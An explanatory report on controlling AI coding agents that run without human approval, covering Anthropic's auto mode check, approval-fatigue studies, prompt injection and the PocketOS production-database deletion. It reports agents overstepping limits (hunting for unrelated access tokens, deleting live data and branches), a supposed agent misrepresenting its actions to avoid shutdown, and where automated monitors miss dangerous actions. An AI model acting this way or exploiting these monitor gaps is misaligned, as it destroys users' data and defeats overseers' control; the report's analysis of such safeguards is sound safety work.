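# Controlling AI agents that run unattended, and how security teams keep up with rapid updates

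## What an unattended agent is, and what controlling one involves

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. A language model alone produces only text, but with tools it can read files, run commands, search the web or change records in other systems. It uses the result of each action to choose the next.

Many agents pause before a risky step until a person allows it. In an unattended run, no person approves the individual actions, whether the user is asleep or sitting at the screen with approval prompts switched off. The agent can act on real files, accounts and machines without prior review, so the people responsible for those systems need other ways to keep it within bounds.

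### How the loop works

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix the failing tests in an online shop's code before going home for the night. (Tests are small programs that check whether the main program still works.) The request goes to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions. The harness passes the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for one action, in this case running the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output to the model as new text. Three tests have failed, and the error messages point to a file that calculates discounts. The model's next tool calls are to read that file, change two lines and run the tests again. The harness carries out each call and returns the result before the model makes the next one. This continues until the model replies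 with a final answer and no further tool call. In the morning the programmer finds the altered code and a short message about it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes nearly the same sequence in *How Claude Code works*, a guide to its coding agent. A real run can chain dozens of such actions. The model picks each step based on the last, so a programmer who leaves the agent running overnight cannot know in advance which commands it will run. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka uses "agent" for the whole system that keeps calling the model, with the model as one component. This distinction is useful for control because the model only requests tool calls and the harness carries them out, which makes the harness a natural place to block one.

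An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of its actions in one run. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, gives observers another clue to what the agent may do next. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run reaches that limit, Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can be lost when this happens. An instruction to leave the payment code alone, given at six in the evening, might be gone by midnight. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads in every session.

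### Five things that "control" can mean

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends human approval, live monitoring, interruption, reversal, auditing and strict limits on access. The guidance comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These measures amount to five jobs, each of which is easier with ordinary software.

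The first job is to limit what the agent can reach. Under the rule security teams call least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The developer of a payroll program can list the files and services it uses, because the code names them. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so whoever sets its permissions has to guess what it will need and is tempted to allow too much. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A sandbox, an isolated computer environment, limits the damage if the guess is wrong. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone must configure each new capability in a sandbox, and that a task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

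Someone can also check actions before they happen, usually through an approval prompt, which pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. A reviewer can read an ordinary script once and know roughly what it will do on every later run, but an agent composes its commands as it goes and can respond to the same request with different actions, so someone has to keep reviewing them. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes this oversight as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. In Claude Code, Anthropic addressed this by giving most of the checking to another model.

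Watching the run differs from approving its steps, since actions that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody wanted. An agent's normal behaviour changes with each assignment, which makes it harder to set an alarm for unusual activity than on a conventional server, where operators know the normal traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can outpace human monitoring, and that some of their tools may operate outside the monitored part of the system.

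Controlling an agent also involves stopping it and undoing what it did. In Claude Code, a single key cancels the running tool call, but someone has to be there to press it. The harness also copies each file before the agent edits it, so the user can restore the old version. Anthropic acknowledges that these copies can't undo changes to remote systems such as databases and live deployments. An administrator who ends an ordinary scheduled job usually knows which process to kill and which backup to restore. An agent may have started other agents or changed outside services, and the operator has to find these before reversing anything.

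The last job is to establish, after the run, what happened and why. For this an organisation needs an audit trail, a record that shows what was done, by which agent and on whose authority. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine, which is a good start on showing what was done. A programmer can often rerun a failed ordinary program with the same input, see the same failure and trace it to a line of code, but an agent may well do something else the second time. Agents' logs are long and repetitive, and the model's decisions remain opaque even when the log is complete. It can also be hard to establish who authorised an action. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a purchasing agent's privileges and approves payments under its trusted identity, leaving records that look legitimate.

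One kind of control can work while another fails. A good sandbox protects the rest of the network even if nobody is watching the agent. But if the agent deletes a database, even a perfect log of its actions will not restore the data.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic traces dangerous actions to four causes, and illustrates some of them with cases adapted from an internal log of incidents.

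An overeager action is meant to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking permission, searched configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task. Such behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like competent problem-solving.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it acts on a wrong belief about what its action will affect. A user of a shared computing cluster told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

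In prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect an agent by planting text in material it reads. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that tells an agent monitoring the inbox to download malicious software. The agent has to read the email to do its work, and the user's request and the attacker's instructions both reach the model as text.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. For example, an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic evaluates every model for this before release, but wrote, when its Sonnet 4.6 model was doing the checking, that it did not see this cause in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate states that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception. Both statements could be true, since a system can show a capacity in tests that has not appeared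 in ordinary work. Anthropic was also judging only its own models, at one point in time.

These causes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, from a remote server. Anthropic counts this as overeager, though a misreading is surely a mistake as well. The Australian guidance has a harder case, in which an agent told to maximise a system's running time switches off security updates because they require restarts. That could be excessive zeal or a wrong goal, depending on what one thinks the model was pursuing, and the command in the log would look the same either way. As Anthropic points out, the cause hardly matters for a check that blocks actions, since the check should block the action whatever produced it. But it matters a good deal to whoever has to prevent the next incident,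 because a more precise request might have saved the branches but would do little against a planted email.

The four causes also leave out the person who asks for something harmful. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider tells an update agent to install a security patch on all devices and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, as instructed. The fault lies with whoever allowed it to delete logs at the request of someone outside the IT team.

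### How common unattended running is

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which is based on millions of interactions. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, and the share rose to over 40% among those with around 750 sessions. Part of the rise may come from users changing their settings, because at that time users had to approve each action by default.

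The same study measured how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat from mid-January. Because the increase was smooth across several model releases, Anthropic took it as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious tasks had contributed, as well as better models.

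Users who approve an agent's actions automatically can still be watching it. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to monitoring the work, but acknowledges that experienced users may have set harder tasks that needed more correction. The monitoring explanation is plausible for someone at a keyboard, but it offers little reassurance about an overnight run. Data from outside customers who build on Anthropic's models suggest a similar gap, with people involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model used for the analysis sometimes classified tool calls as involving a person when they didn't.

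The turn lengths cover only interactive sessions, so they may exclude runs that a script starts with no user present. Nearly half of the customers' tool calls were for software engineering, where a person can test the result afterwards, and habits may differ in medicine or finance.

Newer figures suggest that working without individual approvals has become ordinary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Neither figure measures quite what the February study measured, so they don't show a trend. The change of default probably matters more. From 14 August, new sessions on the main individual and team plans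 began in a mode where an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of a person. Users on those plans who never change the settings now get unattended runs by default. Some customers go further, such as the self-driving company Nuro, whose research agents work overnight and return finished code by morning.

Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated screen checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions in a month. The low rate could mean either that the agents seldom attempted anything dangerous or that the screen missed some of what they attempted. People could not have done the same screening by reading the agents' work themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and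 colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that interactive agents worked six hours for every employee hour by August, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

All of these figures come from Anthropic and concern its own products. Use of other companies' agents may look different.

### A system that changes while it is in use

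The agent a company is running may differ from the one it tested a few months earlier. Its maker replaces the model, revises the harness and adds tools, often on separate schedules. The agent may also save notes from one session that alter its behaviour in the next. Whether a human approves its actions can also depend on the version. According to Anthropic, Claude Code from version 2.1.283 onwards starts interactive terminal sessions with the automated check in place of human approval, while earlier versions do so only on certain plans.

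Test results go out of date quickly under these conditions. On 7 August Anthropic published an outside comparison of Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, using the versions available three weeks earlier, on 17 July. According to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of its automated review the week before, which could change the results. A security team that waits for firmer evidence before installing a new version keeps running the old one, along with any weakness the update would have fixed.

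## Approval prompts in Claude Code and the automated check that replaced them

For most of its history, Claude Code showed an approval prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic, users accepted 93% of these prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August. Auto mode, the new default, leaves these decisions to an automated check. There is good evidence that this check catches more than a person who approves by habit, but it is much less certain whether it catches more than a person who reads each request carefully.

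### Why asking each time fails

An attentive programmer would approve most of an agent's commands because most are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Comparing it with the approval rate for plans is more informative. Claude Code can also describe what it intends to do and ask for approval before it starts, and Anthropic reported in August that users reject 39% of these plans. Some of the gap must come from taste, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. But a plan also appears once, in ordinary language, while the user is thinking about the task, whereas approval prompts appear dozens or hundreds of times a day, often as a line of code in the middle of other work.

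Many people who tire of the prompts write rules that approve actions in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some 5% had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because such a program can do almost anything a shell command can. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, hardly anyone who wrote a rule wrote a narrow one. A rule that a programmer writes to get through a tedious hour still applies when the agent runs unattended overnight.

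Researchers outside the company have also found approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

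These practitioners still care about risk. About 77% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% would never give an agent full administrator rights. Giving more attention to requests that look dangerous is sensible, but it works badly against overeager actions, which tend to look like ordinary problem-solving.

Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving actions either. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve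 actions without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without checking. Perhaps people check better when they have something concrete to look at. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they probably make developers look more careful than they are.

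Salerno and colleagues warn against letting the software learn from past answers and stop asking about actions the user has often approved. If people click "allow" because they are tired or late, the system will count those approvals as preferences too.

### What auto mode does with each action

In auto mode, the agent that repairs an online shop's failing tests overnight begins by reading the file that calculates discounts. The harness carries out this call without a check because reading and searching are on a fixed allowlist of tools that cannot change anything. The user's own allow rules also still apply if they are narrow. Auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, including the Python rules many users had written, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would bypass the check. The suspended rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

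The agent then edits the file. Auto mode also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them in version control, the system that records each change to the code. If the agent later runs a program it wrote, the check is supposed to judge at that point what the program does.

Running the tests is a shell command, and shell commands do go to the check, as do web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine and requests to start more agents. The check begins with a fast filter, a language model that gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. It should allow the test command immediately.

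Suppose the agent tries to tidy up by overwriting the project's shared history on a remote server. The filter flags this, which triggers a slower second check that runs only on flagged actions. The same model rereads the same material, but reasons before it answers. It compares the action with more than twenty block rules, looks for an exception, and assesses whether the user authorised it. The rules cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on material the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review on shared systems. By default, the check treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted, but the customer can add the company's own services. By August, Anthropic had also created a category of actions that the check should refuse even when the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

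A block doesn't end the run. The harness sends the agent the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer route, not work around the boundary. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt, and the user got a prompt asking what to do next.

After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in total, auto mode goes back to asking a person for approval. This limit guards against an agent that keeps trying variations until one gets through. If nobody is available at night, an ordinary session would have to wait at the prompt until morning, while the harness ends a non-interactive run started by a script.

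Letting an agent continue after a refusal has a drawback that is harder to measure. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Someone who refuses access to a password file may mean to rule out only that file, or every method that needs the password, and a plain "no" doesn't show which.

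### Why the check does not read the agent's arguments

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out everything else, including the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier actions.

The explanations are removed because a capable model can argue well for a bad action. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a server definitely belonged to the team, and this could persuade a second model to agree. Without the explanation, the check has to compare the command with what the user asked for.

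Removing the results from the check's input protects against prompt injection, because hostile text usually enters through files, web pages and the output of tools. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the check never receives the file, but it does receive the attempt to send the passwords, which the user never asked for. A separate program scans incoming material before the agent reads it and attaches a warning if the text looks like a hijacking attempt.

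Anthropic also tried giving the check other combinations of input. The check did worse on overeager actions when the input included the agent's messages and the tool results. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

The chosen version also has blind spots. If the agent cancels a job with a certain number, the check's input doesn't show whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up. By August the company had filled some of these gaps by giving the check selected facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, for instance, the check now receives a list of what has changed, and before a code upload its input includes whether the destination is public.

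When one agent starts another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's session, so every task looks authorised. The check therefore examines the instruction when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's whole history when the results come back. The later review can only attach a warning.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic's first published results date from March 2026, when the check ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model. The company has since changed the check. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the full process blocked about 40 harmless actions, a false positive rate of 0.4%. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions.

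The check missed 17% of real overeager actions, or about nine of 52. The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that an agent attempted in a real session and that somebody caught and labelled. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, so the second check accounted for about six in ten of the misses by releasing actions the filter had flagged. In exchange, it cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%.

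The misses seem to come from how the check interprets consent. In most of those Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or the overwriting of shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the check took this as permission to overwrite history, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

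Suppose a company's unattended agents attempt five overeager actions in one night, and the check has a 17% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. Using the low and high ends of the miss rate's confidence interval, that chance is about 38% and 83%, respectively.

All the assumptions are open to doubt. Five attempts would be a lot for one agent in one night, though perhaps not for a company running thousands. The 52 cases came from Anthropic's own staff, and other people's agents may go wrong in different ways. Independence is the least plausible assumption, because the check tends to fail by misreading what the user agreed to. If all five actions follow from the same vague instruction, the check may well misread it all five times. If the check always gets all five right or all five wrong, the chance of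 any miss in a night falls to 17%, but all five actions go through on the nights it fails. The average number of misses is 0.85 either way. The calculation also omits how much damage each action would do, which depends mostly on what the agent has access to.

### The August study of 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked with the agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

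| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the check stopped 89%. (Anthropic published the totals for each side and the two figures for disagreement, and the other cells follow by subtraction.)

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. So keeping a habitual approver behind the check adds very little. The testers also did worse than usual on the 116 commands the check allowed, refusing about 5%, perhaps because those commands looked more innocent to both the model and the testers.

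The study also measured approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed the same. Fatigue within the session can't explain the low early rate, so testers either arrived with a habit of approving or had too little reason to care.

### Is the check safer than a person?

Anthropic claims that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and the testers were not working on their own code. A programmer might look harder at a command to delete their own database. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the check's known weakness is in cases where a command is obviously dangerous but it is unclear whether the user consented to it. The study gives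 results only for dangerous commands, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore has to be read alongside the low rate of false alarms from March, which was measured on a different version of the check.

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain words, with the recipient or the amount. Participants who decided on every action refused about 60% of the seven that went beyond the task.

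In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unauthorised actions, and participants still approved almost half of the seven. Any design that falls back on a person can therefore let unauthorised actions through, even when the model refers the right ones for review.

Members of a third group could write rules in advance, and for 114 of their 140 rules they chose to be asked each time. They blocked only about 40% of the unauthorised actions. Claude Code's users, by contrast, had written broad permissions, perhaps because they had already been through weeks of prompts when they wrote their rules, while Yan's participants had not yet seen any.

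Yan's results and Anthropic's aren't directly comparable, because an unwanted lounge pass is a matter of judgement, unlike a destructive command, and Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes. Still, people refused far more often when shown a few prompts in readable language than when shown a long series of shell commands, which suggests that the 13.6% reflects a bad way of asking as much as it reflects the people being asked.

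Anthropic also examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These were real projects, which answers one objection to the August experiment. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work. The shares also depend on how many mild cases the safety systems flagged in each mode, because Anthropic examined only flagged sessions.

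In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated review was 5.83%. With auto mode's check switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the models' own resistance, and little could be learned from the test about what auto mode adds.

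Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened it in response, the share of these attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The check also improved on attacks Anthropic had never been shown.

Simon Willison, a programmer who has long written about AI agent security, accepted in August that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation. He worries more about prompt injection than accidental damage, and gave the example of an outside software package whose instructions include running a harmful tool as a routine step. He didn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against that.

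Independent tests lend some support to his caution. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. Yan summarises the finding as some missed escalations, which is consistent with the problems with consent that Anthropic found in its own tests.

The test closest to Willison's example came in October, in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It used 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of them with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran with no approval. In another 102 tasks, the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these with auto mode, compared with 71.6% without approval. In one of them, the user requested a database migration, and the check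 allowed the requested command, which ran a program that also deleted three tables.

These figures don't measure the product's failure rate. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, and an OpenAI model replaced Anthropic's in the check. The runs without approval also used a different harness, and the researchers were promoting their own system. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the model. The same command can run different programs in different projects, and a check that receives only the command cannot tell which program will run.

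The Caper system runs each command first in a sealed copy of the workspace. A second model then reviews the changes, and Caper restores the earlier state if that model rejects them. When Caper replaced the built-in check in Claude Code, with the same agent and the same judging model, harm in the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On the ordinary tasks it fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper can't reverse anything that leaves the sealed copy, so the tests ran with the network switched off. Much of what an overnight agent does, such as updating a remote service, would need another safeguard.

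### Cursor's version

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has made a similar system the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason as Anthropic, which is that people stop reading prompts after seeing enough of them. Like Anthropic's check, Cursor's is a model that judges each action against the user's request and returns its objections to the agent so that work can continue.

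The main difference is that Cursor's check can open files in the workspace before it decides, so it can read a program the agent is trying to run. That should help it catch harm hidden in a tool, but it also exposes the check to any text an attacker has planted in those files, a risk Anthropic tried to avoid.

Reading the files may not be enough to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, either. Wu, Chen and colleagues tried an approver that predicted a command's effects from the command and the files it referred to. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of the same tasks, apparently because its predictions were too uncertain. The researchers didn't test Cursor's product, which uses a different model and different instructions.

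Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations involve at least one interruption of the user. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures don't measure how safe the check is. Gomes and McPeak tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from their own developers' work, plus invented dangerous cases, but they give no miss rate to compare with Anthropic's 17% or 11%. They also describe a problem that any such check might have. When given the same case ten times, the check sometimes allowed it six times and blocked it four times, which they treated as a sign that its instructions were too vague.

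### High-stakes work, and what changed in October

Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on).

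The advice is sound, but following it takes the kind of attention that people lose over 50 prompts in a row. It would be easier to follow if the agent did the routine work under the automated check and left the few dangerous steps for a person to approve in the morning, with a readable account of what each would change. The rejected plans and Yan's participants both suggest that people can still say no in those conditions.

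A company that wants this arrangement has to enforce it, since an agent may overlook a written request. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an instruction in a project file as only a preference, a permission rule as a control, and a sandbox as a boundary set by the operating system. A policy managed by the organisation is the only safeguard that users cannot switch off. This is important for scheduled work, because a routine that starts by itself at night runs with every credential the user has connected.

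On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would extend beyond Claude Code. From the following week it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Administrators of larger organisations would get an email before their default changed, which gives them another update to assess. The announcement contained no new test results, and Anthropic notes that the data in its August article apply only to Claude Code. Some of the reasoning behind auto mode is also specific to programming. Auto mode does not check edits inside a project because version control can reverse them, but few people keep their email or spreadsheets under version control.

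## When an agent deletes live data: access, limits and undoing the damage

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and vehicles. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The deletion took a single command and, by the company's account, nine seconds. For more than 30 hours PocketOS's hosting provider couldn't say whether the data could be recovered, but the company got it back that Sunday.

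### What happened at PocketOS

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion and before the recovery. PocketOS was using Cursor's agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. The volume was on servers run by Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

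To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a secret string that authorizes a program to give commands to a service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed far more powerful operations, including deleting volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give commands, and Railway's servers deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production data that PocketOS's customers depended on.

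The backups disappeared at the same moment. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but Crane complains that the warning was buried. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

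Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that both companies later confirmed the recovery to ABC News, the American network. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes from when he and Crane connected. This excludes most of the outage, since Crane's first post describes alerting Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion.

Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent listed the rules it had broken and admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. If that is right, the agent was overeager and also made an honest mistake about the target. Crane calls the answer a confession, but the model wrote it after the event, so even if it is plausible, it doesn't prove what produced the command. The command itself is firmer evidence, and Railway has published the same one. Crane doesn't mention whether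 Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether anyone had a chance to refuse this one.

### What the two companies disagree about

Railway engineer Abdelwahab gave the company's version in the blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the API deleted the volume at once and that the customer had no way to undo it. But he disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token amounts to full control. He says Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's screens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Crane seems to have been right that nothing warned him, though wrong about what Railway offered.

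They also disagree about whether the deletion destroyed the backups. According to Abdelwahab, it made them look unavailable in the interface, while Railway still had separate "disaster backups" at another site. Crane had good reason to fear they were gone. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) is a thread by another customer who, on 13 April, had deleted the wrong live volume with the same API command while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread ends without a recovery. The customer doesn't mention an agent.

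It is less clear whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Abdelwahab writes that it did, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently full. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* refers instead to a more recent backup, so data added between that backup and the deletion could be missing. None of these accounts gives a number of missing records. The figure of nine seconds comes only from Crane, though Railway's account doesn't contradict it.

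### Which safeguards would have changed the outcome

Least privilege would have prevented the deletion if the token had had the right kind of limit. Railway's narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, mostly restrict where a program can act. A token for the staging environment should have been unable to delete a live volume. But PocketOS used its token to manage domains, probably including those of its live services, so it may have needed a token for the live environment, which might still have been able to delete the volume. A token that could only change domains would have been safer. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside applications that act on a user's behalf offers permissions that specific.

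A short-lived credential would probably have helped too. The agent found a long-lived token on disk. If the token had expired an hour after someone last changed a domain, it would most likely no longer have worked when the agent found it. But expiry does not protect against an agent that misuses a credential it has just received for its own task.

Railway now directs agents to a connection that issues short-lived tokens, stores none of them on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that this setup prevents an agent from going rogue. The new connection also doesn't disable old tokens still saved in files.

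PocketOS had already separated its test system from its live one, and the agent was working on the test side. The separation failed because one token worked on both. In July 2025, a coding agent made by another company, Replit, similarly deleted data from a customer's live database during development work. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. Separate databases would have helped PocketOS only if the two systems also had separate credentials and those for the live system were kept off the machine where the agent ran. Crane came to accept this, saying in a reply quoted by PC Gamer that the company's mistake was having a production key on its computer.

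Backups beyond the agent's reach would have let PocketOS restore its data instead of losing a weekend, though they would not have prevented the deletion. Only changes made since the last copy would have been lost. Railway's off-site copies did eventually allow a restoration, but PocketOS couldn't restore them itself and had to wait for Railway. If PocketOS had kept a copy with a different provider, under a password that wasn't stored on the agent's machine, it could have started restoring on Friday afternoon.

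The simplest remedy was to delay deletion. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours. Deletions through the API were immediate until the week of the incident, when Railway added the same delay. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so the delay would have been enough to save the data.

That protection applies only when a whole volume is deleted. In a later thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same recovery PocketOS got. The reply said the safeguard did not apply because the volume itself had not been deleted. For such erasures, Railway offers continuous archiving, which copies each change to a separate storage area so that the customer can restore the database to a chosen moment. An agent with a token that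 could also delete that storage area could still destroy both copies.

### What 290 reports of misused files have in common

PocketOS became famous partly because its founder's post drew more than 6.8 million views. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then checked its work.

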